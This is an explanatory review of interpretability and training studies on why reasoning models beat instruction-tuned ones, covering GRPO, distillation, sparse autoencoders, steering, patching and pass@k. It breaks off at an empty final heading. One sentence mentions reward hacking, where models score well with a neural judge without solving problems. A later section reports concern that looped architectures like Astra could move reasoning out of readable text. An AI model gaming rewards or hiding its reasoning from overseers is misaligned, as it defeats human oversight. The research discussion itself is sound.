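# Why reasoning models outperform instruction-tuned models: what interpretability studies have found

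## Reasoning models, their training, and the tools for looking inside them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. The first well-known example was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were public, so anyone with enough computing power could examine its internals. Reasoning models outperform otherwise similar models that answer directly, especially in mathematics, programming and science, and researchers still disagree about why. The written steps can't settle the question because they may not match the computation that produced the answer. Some researchers have therefore turned to interpretability, the study of the numbers inside a network while it runs. This work requires access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models of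 modest size, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one and adds it to the network's input for the next step. This loop can produce a whole proof, including a change of approach partway through.

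Developers build these systems in stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well follow one exam question with another. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Further training on requests and good responses turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers directly. DeepSeek-V3 is the instruction-tuned model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. A reasoning model, which some papers call a "thinking model", has been trained in long chains of thought. The text it writes before its final answer is the reasoning trace, which DeepSeek's format encloses in a pair of tags.

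The line between a base model and a reasoning model is blurry. DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the base model's training text as plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But some of those pages contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written, and the large share of mathematics and code had already exposed the base model to a good deal of worked reasoning.

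### The two training routes

One way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more probable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The team used a rule to compare final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran code for programming problems against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning inside the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The team avoided using another neural network as judge for these tasks because, over a long training run, models learn to score well with such a judge without solving the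 problem, which is known as reward hacking.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (The exact figures depend on which standard deviation one uses, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by G − 1 inside the root gives +1.62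 and −0.54.)

Training then adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantage become more probable and answers with negative advantage less so. For each answer, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The part of the objective that does the work is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

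The clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability too much in one update, and a separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If only one is right, it scores +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight than a common one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The textbook also notes that every token in an answer receives the same score. A wrong step in a correct answer therefore becomes more likely, along with the step that corrected it. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of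 2,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 200. Growth in answer length under GRPO is therefore not always a sign that the extra text is useful. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a corrected objective.

RL can only reinforce an answer that the model has written. This makes it reasonable to suspect elicitation, meaning that training gets the model to use an ability it already had, but doesn't prove it. Updates change the distribution the model samples from, so after a thousand of them, an approach that was very unlikely at the start may turn up often enough to earn a reward.

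*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an older RL algorithm than GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models without fine-tuning them first. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. With the paper's settings, the advantage at each token is the answer's final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point, which is then normalised across the batch. The critic's prediction replaces the group mean used in GRPO. The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for format.

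The other route is distillation, in which a developer collects reasoning traces from a stronger model and trains a weaker one to reproduce them token by token, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (training on example outputs). Guo and colleagues made a family of small models this way, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and Qwen and Llama models as the students. Distillation provides a much denser training signal than RL, because a trace of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 targets, while an RL attempt of the same length receives one reward. It can also train the student on techniques that the student would almost never have produced itself, because the targets come from the teacher.

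Well-known reasoning models often combine supervised fine-tuning and RL. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1 in several stages. DeepSeek first used RL to produce R1-Zero, then fine-tuned on chains of thought from R1-Zero and other sources, and then applied more RL. It then started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and finished with another round of RL. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model of the Qwen series, also went through supervised fine-tuning and RL, according to its model card. R1-Zero and the Open-Reasoner-Zero models are better suited to studying the effect of RL alone.

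### Layers, activations and five tools

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of its attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a block that processes each token's vector separately. QwQ-32B has 64 layers with 40 heads in each. The vector at a given layer and token is called the activation, written x below. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an activation contains 1,536 numbers, and a single number usually has no meaning that a person could name. Directions in the space of activations are often easier to interpret, and most of the tools are used to find them.

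A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might record activations at the end of many half-finished solutions, label each solution as on track or not, and train the probe to predict the label. If it predicts well on new solutions, the activations carry that information. This correlation doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information.

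A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It encodes an activation as a list of feature strengths f, then decodes the list back into an approximate activation:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero, either by penalizing their total or, in the Top-K version, by keeping only the K largest. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction. Researchers or another language model read the passages where a feature is strongest, and the feature is given a label for what it seems to respond to, such as "checks an earlier result". The label is a guess from examples and can be wrong, for instance when the feature responds to the word "check" wherever it occurs.

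In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) take into account two further limits of SAEs. An SAE picks directions that capture variation in the activations, but these may not affect what the model writes. Also, two large SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with mostly different features. Venhoff and colleagues cite a matching rate of about 30 per cent from earlier work. They use very small SAEs, with between 5 and 50 features, partly because they want only the broadest categories.

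Steering is an intervention. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where v is a chosen direction and α its strength. The direction may be an SAE feature, the average difference between activations on two kinds of text, or the outcome of a search. If the model starts to backtrack when v is present, then adding v is sufficient for backtracking in that model, at that layer and strength. An untouched model may still backtrack by some other means. Sufficiency for a behaviour is also much less than sufficiency for accuracy, since a model can write "wait, let me check" a hundred times and confirm the same mistake. A careful steering experiment includes random directions of the same length as a control, because a large enough push in any direction changes the output.

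In ablation, by contrast, the researcher removes a component and measures what the model can no longer do. The removal can be done by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, or by subtracting from x the part that lies along v. A drop in accuracy suggests that the component was necessary. This test can mislead in two ways. Other components may compensate, making a part that normally matters look unnecessary. The removal may also do general damage and so reveal little about reasoning in particular. Comparing the drop with the drop on unrelated tasks, and with the drop from removing random parts, guards against the second error.

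In activation patching, a researcher runs a network twice, for example on a problem it solves and on an altered version it fails, and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the second run now succeeds, the copied activation carried enough information to restore the right answer. Copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the activation is necessary for the right answer. Patching is a cleaner test than zeroing an activation because the inserted value is one the network actually produces. Researchers can also patch between two models trained from the same base, because their layers have the same shape.

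The usual summary of such comparisons is the gap recovered. If a base model scores 40 per cent, the reasoning model 80 per cent and the base model with an intervention 60 per cent, the intervention recovers half of the gap.

### Counting success over many tries

Accuracy on a single attempt says how reliable a model is. It says less about what the model can do on a good day, and for that researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p,

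$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a 5 per cent chance per try becomes 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent, over 64 tries. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders over a whole benchmark. For example, a model with a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on each try has a pass@1 of 5 per cent. A model with a 40 per cent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest has a pass@1 of 20 per cent. With 64 tries per problem, the first model's expected score rises to 96 per cent and the second's to 50 per cent. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in work by Yue and colleagues, where base models caught up with their RL-trained versions at large k. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that RL had uncovered abilities that the base models already had.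 The survey also cites work that found RL-trained models producing solutions that the base model did not.

A high pass@k can overstate what a base model is able to work out, unless someone checks the working as well as the answer, because a model that guesses many times may be right by chance. On a four-option question, 64 random guesses are almost certain to include the right letter. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers use heavily as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses include the right answer about 6 per cent of the time, and a thousand do about 63 per cent of the time.

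### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is that reasoning models do better because they do more computation. A network performs roughly the same number of steps for each token, so a short answer gets a few dozen passes through the layers and a long trace gets thousands, and each pass can use the intermediate results already written. If so, a reasoning model should process any given token much as related models do, with the same features active in the same layers. Its advantage should also shrink when the instruction-tuned model writes at equal length, if the extra text contains real intermediate steps. In a variant of this explanation, training makes the network use more of its layers on each token, which could be tested by measuring what each layer contributes.

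Venhoff and colleagues favour a different account for RL-trained models, in which the base model already has behaviours such as checking a result, backing out of a dead end or setting a subgoal, and training improves their timing. If so, directions for those behaviours should exist in the base model's activations, and adding them there should produce the behaviours. Accuracy should rise when the steering is applied at the points where the reasoning model would use these behaviours, and much less when it is applied at random points. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that nearly all of the base models it examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote the "aha" passages of self-correction that had seemed a product of RL. This is consistent with the account, though such passages don't prove that the model actually corrects its errors.

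Alternatively, training may build new mechanisms, such as features or attention heads with no counterpart in the base model. Ablating them should then remove the reasoning model's advantage, and no steering of the base model should fully replace them. Such mechanisms are more likely to be found in distilled models, because distillation trains a model on another model's outputs. This account is hard to confirm because its main prediction is that steering will fail, and steering can also fail because the researcher searched badly. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own weaker results on distilled models.

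Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that a reasoning trace is organised like a debate among several voices with different temperaments and expertise, and that their disagreement exposes errors. If so, a reasoning model should show a wider range of personality- and expertise-related features than an instruction-tuned model, even when their traces are equally long, and steering it towards a conversational feature should improve its answers. This account is hard to distinguish from the timing account because a phrase such as "But that can't be right" is both an objection from a second voice and an act of verification. Comparing these traces with monologues that verify just as often would help show whether the voices add anything.

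The last explanation is that training only improves the formatting of answers or the recall of memorised material. A base model may lose marks because it never states a final answer where the grading program looks for one. Or the test questions may have been in its training data (contamination), and RL may only have made the stored answers easier to retrieve. If the gains come from formatting, a better prompt should also produce them, and training should change little inside the network beyond the tokens around the answer. Gains from recall should disappear on problems written after the training data was collected, and the answer might be readable from the activations before the model has done any working. Both possibilities have some support. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5 base models improve by about 60 per cent without the prompt template, which suggests that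 Qwen may have trained them on questions and answers joined together. Hu, Zhang and colleagues saw the correct format emerge early in RL, without a specific reward for it.

These accounts can all be partly true, and their relative importance can differ between models. Better timing of a behaviour such as backtracking usually makes a trace longer too, so a correlation between length and accuracy supports at least two of these accounts. The conclusions researchers can draw from an experiment also depend on which model they compare with the reasoning model.

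### The baseline problem

Three sets of pairs come up again and again in this literature:

| Reasoning model | Comparison model | What the comparison model is | Shared base model | Training of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | instruction-tuned | DeepSeek-V3-Base | supervised fine-tuning and RL in several stages |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-32B | supervised fine-tuning and RL |
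| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5 of the same size | base model | the comparison model itself | RL only |

Kim and colleagues use the first two pairs, and Venhoff and colleagues use the third, along with distilled models and QwQ-32B. Both groups compare each reasoning model with a base model, but a difference from the base model may not be a difference from the instruction-tuned model. If a base model scores 40 per cent, its instruction-tuned version 70 and its reasoning version 90, then an intervention on the base model that recovers 60 per cent of the gap to the reasoning model only matches the instruction-tuned model's score. The experiment would look successful but might explain nothing about why reasoning models beat instruction-tuned ones. Qwen publishes instruction-tuned versions of its Qwen2.5 models, so it would not be hard to add them to the comparison for the Open-Reasoner-Zero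 pairs.

Comparisons with an instruction-tuned model have a different weakness. R1 and V3 were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but each has had training that the other lacks. V3 has also had some reasoning training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek distilled material from an R1-series model into it. In the report's test on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, such distillation raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent and nearly doubled the average answer length, from 769 tokens to 1,510.

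The version of V3 used as the baseline also matters. Kim and colleagues compare R1-0528 with V3-0324, a March 2025 update that DeepSeek (2025) advertised as a "major boost in reasoning performance". The update raised V3's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 59.1 to 68.4 per cent, according to company figures reported by China Daily (2025); the original R1 scored 71.5. A baseline that has already moved this far towards the reasoning model will tend to make internal differences look smaller than a model with no such training would. Where Kim and colleagues still find a large difference, the choice of baseline probably didn't produce it. A comparison of R1 with V3 that finds no difference may do so because V3 had already learned the behaviour from models related to R1.

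## Longer answers and deeper computation as the explanation

Researchers can avoid most of these baseline problems by training both kinds of model themselves, from the same base model and on the same questions. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, using Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They generated the training data with a teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The teacher answered each question once directly and once with a reasoning trace, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers, about 1.3 million on general subjects and 300,000 on mathematics. The team fine-tuned the base models on the direct answers to make instruction-tuned models, and on the traces to make reasoning models. They used no RL, so the results apply only to distillation.

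The direct answers also contained some working, so for mathematics the experiment compares short working with long working. When asked for the limit of ((n − 10)/(n + 1))^(3n+1) as n grows, the teacher wrote 1,417 characters of numbered steps in direct mode and 11,225 characters in reasoning mode, and reached e⁻³³ both times.

Boizard and colleagues tested the students on twelve benchmarks in four groups. The table gives the results for students trained on the general questions. The last column shows results for students trained first on direct answers and then on traces, in varying proportions.

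| Task type | Benchmarks | Reasoning students against instruction-tuned students | Share of reasoning data at which gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | Winogrande, OpenBookQA, MMLU-Misc | small or inconsistent gains; direct answers remain competitive below 1.5B | about 25% |
| General, open-ended | SQuAD, CoQA, IFEval | a 3B reasoning student matches or comes close to a 14B instruction-tuned one | still rising at 100% |
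| Mathematics, multiple choice | AQuA-RAT, MMLU-Math, MMLU-Pro-Math | same as above | about 75% |
| Mathematics, open-ended | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME | same as above | still rising at 100% |

In three of the four groups, long traces helped about as much as making the model nearly five times larger. But reasoning took about 7 times as much computation as answering directly on open-ended tasks, and 10 to 15 times as much on general multiple-choice tasks, where it helped least. If computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a 3B reasoning student uses about one and a half times as much computation on open-ended tasks as the 14B instruction-tuned student it matches. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper with 18 benchmarks, reports that the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers. Reasoning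 students reached the best available trade-off between performance and computation only on open-ended tasks and only at 7B and above.

The design doesn't control for two other differences between the students. A reasoning student trains on several times as many tokens, and the final answers it learns from are probably more often right, because the teacher wrote them in reasoning mode. Both differences would raise its score even if writing longer answers at test time didn't help.

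Training on reasoning traces doesn't always help. On the medical benchmarks in *Medmarks* (2026), reasoning versions of models usually beat their instruction-tuned counterparts, but the reasoning versions of the Ministral models did worse on almost every dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. *Medmarks* lists several possible causes, including forgetting and too little training, but doesn't establish which is responsible.

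### Fixed work per token

The computation hypothesis explains why long traces should help with some tasks much more than others. Each token passes through the same L layers, and an attention head in one layer can use only what the layers below it produced, for the current token and earlier ones. If the model answers immediately, any calculation in which each step needs the previous result must therefore fit into L layers. Writing a token removes this limit, because the next pass starts again from the bottom layer with that token as input. With T tokens written before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent layers grows from L to (T + 1)L. For QwQ-32B, a trace of 1,000 tokens raises this maximum from 64 to 64,064.

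Suppose a small network can do two dependent arithmetic operations in one pass, and its task is to start with 17, multiply by 6, subtract 35, multiply by 4 and add 9. If it must answer immediately, it can only compute 17 × 6 = 102 and 102 − 35 = 67, so its final answer is a guess. If it can write down intermediate results, it writes 67 and uses that on the next pass to compute 67 × 4 = 268 and 268 + 9 = 277. (A number may take several tokens, but this doesn't affect the argument.) With forty operations, the written version needs about twenty such passes, while an immediate answer is still a guess however well the network has learned arithmetic.

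Not every long problem has this structure. To add eight numbers, a network can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Recalling a fact may require no intermediate results. If the hypothesis is right, gains should be large on problems with long chains of dependent steps and small on questions of knowledge, which is roughly the pattern Boizard and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues cite a related result in their survey, that more computation at test time does not reliably make models more accurate about facts. The good results on SQuAD and CoQA fit the hypothesis less well, since many of their questions only require finding a phrase in a passage.

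Boizard and colleagues also varied the length of answers after training. When they cut off generation at a fixed number of tokens, accuracy fell substantially. When they raised the limit from 16,384 tokens, the maximum in training, to 32,768, accuracy rose on some mathematics tasks. Because the weights stayed the same, these results are better evidence for the hypothesis than a comparison between two differently trained models. But they don't show whether the extra steps were useful in themselves or just let the model finish, since a model stopped halfway through a solution may never state an answer.

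### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A reasoning model could in principle settle on an answer early and then write a trace that doesn't affect it. The extra passes would then contribute nothing, and the hypothesis would fail. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on three distilled models, R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B. They compared each model with and without its trace, but did not compare it with an instruction-tuned or base model.

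The researchers suppressed the trace by filling it in beforehand with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so that the model went straight to its answer. On MATH-500, having the real trace raised accuracy by about 10 per cent in the distilled models and about 5 per cent in the full R1. On WildBench, a collection of real user requests on many subjects, the distilled models again gained more than the full R1, which gained only marginally. The prompt still told the model to reason step by step, so it could do much of its working in the answer itself. The test therefore measures what the trace adds to an ordinary worked solution, and the gains on MATH-500 may look small for a method that is supposed to multiply the available computation a thousandfold.

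The team then looked at attention. When a model writes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens and takes more from those with larger weights. Across 100 MATH-500 problems per model, the heads placed substantial weight on the trace while the model wrote its answer, more than on the question but less than on the answer already written. The heads with the most weight on the trace were mainly in the middle layers: 8–16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14–22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12–20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. Few of these heads were already known to copy repeated patterns or retrieve facts from a long text.

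Some of this attention weight means little, because a long trace collects more weight than a short question even from a head that spreads its attention evenly. Zhang and colleagues found such heads in the earliest layers. The middle-layer heads behaved differently in the sample problems that the team plotted. As the model wrote its answer, their attention moved forward through the trace in step with it, and often stopped near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the trace turned from solving the problem to checking it. Sometimes their attention followed parallel tracks, which began and ended at such words and seemed to correspond to a second solution or a check. The model seems to be rewriting its solution from the trace, with these heads tracking its position.

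Attention weights can't show whether the answer would have been different without the trace, so Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. In a controlled setting, changing the activations at key tokens in the trace could flip the final answer. The effect suggested that information flows from the trace to the answer through the middle layers, where the heads that follow the trace are also concentrated. This is good evidence that these models use the trace when they answer. It doesn't show that the models needed the trace to find the answer, because a model that had already worked out a result could still copy a corrupted version of it from the text. It also doesn't explain why reasoning models outperform instruction-tuned models, which presumably also read any working they write.

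### Whether each token gets deeper processing

The survey by Hu and colleagues describes two 2025 studies that count against the other variant of the hypothesis, in which training makes the network use more of its layers on each token. Nepal and colleagues found that the layers that matter most for mathematics are largely set by the end of the base model's training and stay the same through later training. The other study, whose first author is also named Hu, measured effective depth, roughly the number of layers that contribute substantially to the output, and found that it was almost the same in reasoning models as in their base models. The survey concludes that the improvement comes from longer contexts, not from deeper computation on each token.

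The results make the deeper-processing variant unlikely, but the survey's conclusion is stronger than they support, because a layer can start computing something different without becoming more or less important. For example, a layer that helps to carry out an algebraic step in the base model might also help to detect when a step has gone wrong after training, and a measure of how much each layer contributes might not change. Equal effective depth is therefore compatible with new attention heads, better timing of old behaviours, or no internal change beyond a tendency to write more. The results also compare depth only with base models. An instruction-tuned model from the same base probably has a similar effective depth, given what Nepal and colleagues found about later training in general, but that is an inference.

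### Evidence against length alone

Boizard and colleagues found that their student models trained to reason were wrong more often when their answers were longer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if only the number of tokens mattered. The extra tokens may not have caused the errors, since hard problems could lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes. Either way, trace length is a poor guide to whether a model has done the necessary computation.

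Trace length also depends on factors other than difficulty. According to Hu and colleagues, Palod and colleagues (2025) found that length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it requires. Another study in the survey, by Shojaee and colleagues, found that reasoning models write more as problems become more complex, up to a point, and then write less even when they have plenty of tokens left. If models allocated computation according to need, length would not depend on closeness to the training data or fall as problems became more complex. A long trace on a benchmark question may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as much as a long chain of dependent steps. This is also a reason to hold length constant when testing other explanations, as Kim and colleagues do in their work on debate-like traces and as the experiments with token cues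 in base models do.

Many traces also continue well after the model has found its answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined these later passages, called reflections, in which a model checks its candidate answer or tries another route. Most of them left the answer unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned models on traces cut at different points, from just after the first candidate answer to after the sixth. Training on the longer versions produced longer responses and better accuracy, as the computation hypothesis would predict. But most of the gain came from the first candidate answer, whose accuracy rose by 3.75 per cent on average, while the later reflections added only 0.3 per cent.

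So most of the benefit of training on long traces came before the models reached the part that made their own traces longer. Boizard and colleagues found similar evidence when they mixed direct answers and reasoning traces from the start of training. With traces making up 25 to 50 per cent of the data, students did significantly better at mathematics than students trained only on direct answers, and their responses stayed concise. However, mixed training was unstable, and above 50 per cent the students switched abruptly to writing long traces. In both experiments, training on traces seems to have improved the solution itself. Exposure to more correct final answers might explain part of the improvement, especially for the students trained on mixed data, but longer answers at test time can't explain all of it.

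None of this refutes the more careful version of the hypothesis, which credits only tokens that carry a needed intermediate result. Checking a correct answer for the tenth time adds no such result, and a wrong intermediate result carries its error into later steps. Written steps make a long calculation possible, but the model still has to choose which steps to write. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites work that reconstructed traces as trees and found that reasoning models outperform base models mainly by exploring more varied solution paths, and less by getting each step right more often. That exploration requires extra length, but a model could also use the same length to work slowly through a single path.

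### Recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra

All the evidence above comes from models that pass each token through the layers once. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra differs in this respect. The journalist Kahn (2026) explained in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* that part of Astra's architecture uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, so some of its reasoning steps are not in natural language.

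A looped transformer passes the activation through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) cites a 2025 Google paper, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, in which a network of k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary network of k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Looping thus adds depth without adding parameters. It can also carry much more information from one pass to the next than text can. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits, while a loop passes on the whole activation, which is 1,536 numbers even in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

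This extends the computation hypothesis rather than contradicting it, since the hypothesis is about dependent steps and doesn't require them to be written. In the arithmetic example, a network that loops twice could do four operations before writing anything, and would give 277 immediately. Counting only written tokens would miss half of the work. A looped model might write a shorter trace than an ordinary one and still do more sequential computation, so trace length would no longer be even a rough measure of that computation. 凤凰网 reported that Astra performs better with far fewer thinking tokens, but gave no controlled comparison to show that the loops were the cause.

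How much of Astra's reasoning has moved out of the text is uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's most advanced models, including Astra, is at most about twice that of GPT-4. If so, nearly all long chains of reasoning must still pass through written tokens, because doubling the depth of each pass adds little compared with a trace of several thousand tokens. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more worried about the next steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes him warning that developers could scale up the loops until a model reasons almost entirely in its activations.

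Interpretability researchers would then lose much of the text they now use as a guide. They currently find a direction for backtracking by collecting sentences in which a model backtracks, and they locate the heads that follow a trace by matching attention to its words. If a model backtracked between the third and fourth loops of a single token, they would have no sentence to collect. They could still, in principle, apply probes and patching to each loop separately, but they would need access to the weights, and OpenAI has not published Astra's.

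## Getting reasoning from base models without further training

A base model may already produce useful reasoning steps some of the time. Researchers can test this without changing its weights by sampling many answers to each problem or by controlling how an answer begins.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by RL alone. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 tries per problem. With one try, the RL-trained model did better on every mathematics benchmark, but the base model caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then passed it. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 tries. Of the 30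 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing (all figures are percentages):

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
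| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. After that, accuracy rose quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the test problems, which looks like overfitting to a small training set. In the same study, three of the five other RL algorithms left pass@256 on the test problems between 69.2 and 69.7, level with the base model's score.

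The programming test started from an instruction-tuned model, so it is closer to a comparison of reasoning and instruction-tuned models. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 20, including only one that the original model hadn't solved. A program rarely passes a set of unit tests by luck, so guessing can't explain this result.

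Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no matter how many attempts both models had. This fits the idea that the distilled model learns new techniques from its teacher.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in mathematics by reading the working for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of tries. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, it did so for 5 of 6.

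These are small samples, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more. They defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model makes G tries and D of them meet this standard, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

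If 40 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only 4 of those use sound reasoning, pass@64 is about 93% and CoT-Pass@64 is about 23%.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another group had trained with RL. With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva.

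The weak point is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1-0528. It might score traces that resemble its own too highly and mark a short but valid solution as incomplete. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and read some of the hardest cases themselves, which reduces random errors but would not remove a consistent bias toward one style.

They also explain how a reward for the final answer can favour sound reasoning. Let p be the share of tries with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With a large group of tries, the average GRPO advantage is

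$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound reasoning,}\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for unsound reasoning,}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these come to about +1.00 and −0.43. So training favours sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. But the argument needs p to be above zero, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that RL strengthens what the base model already does.

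### The limits of repeated sampling

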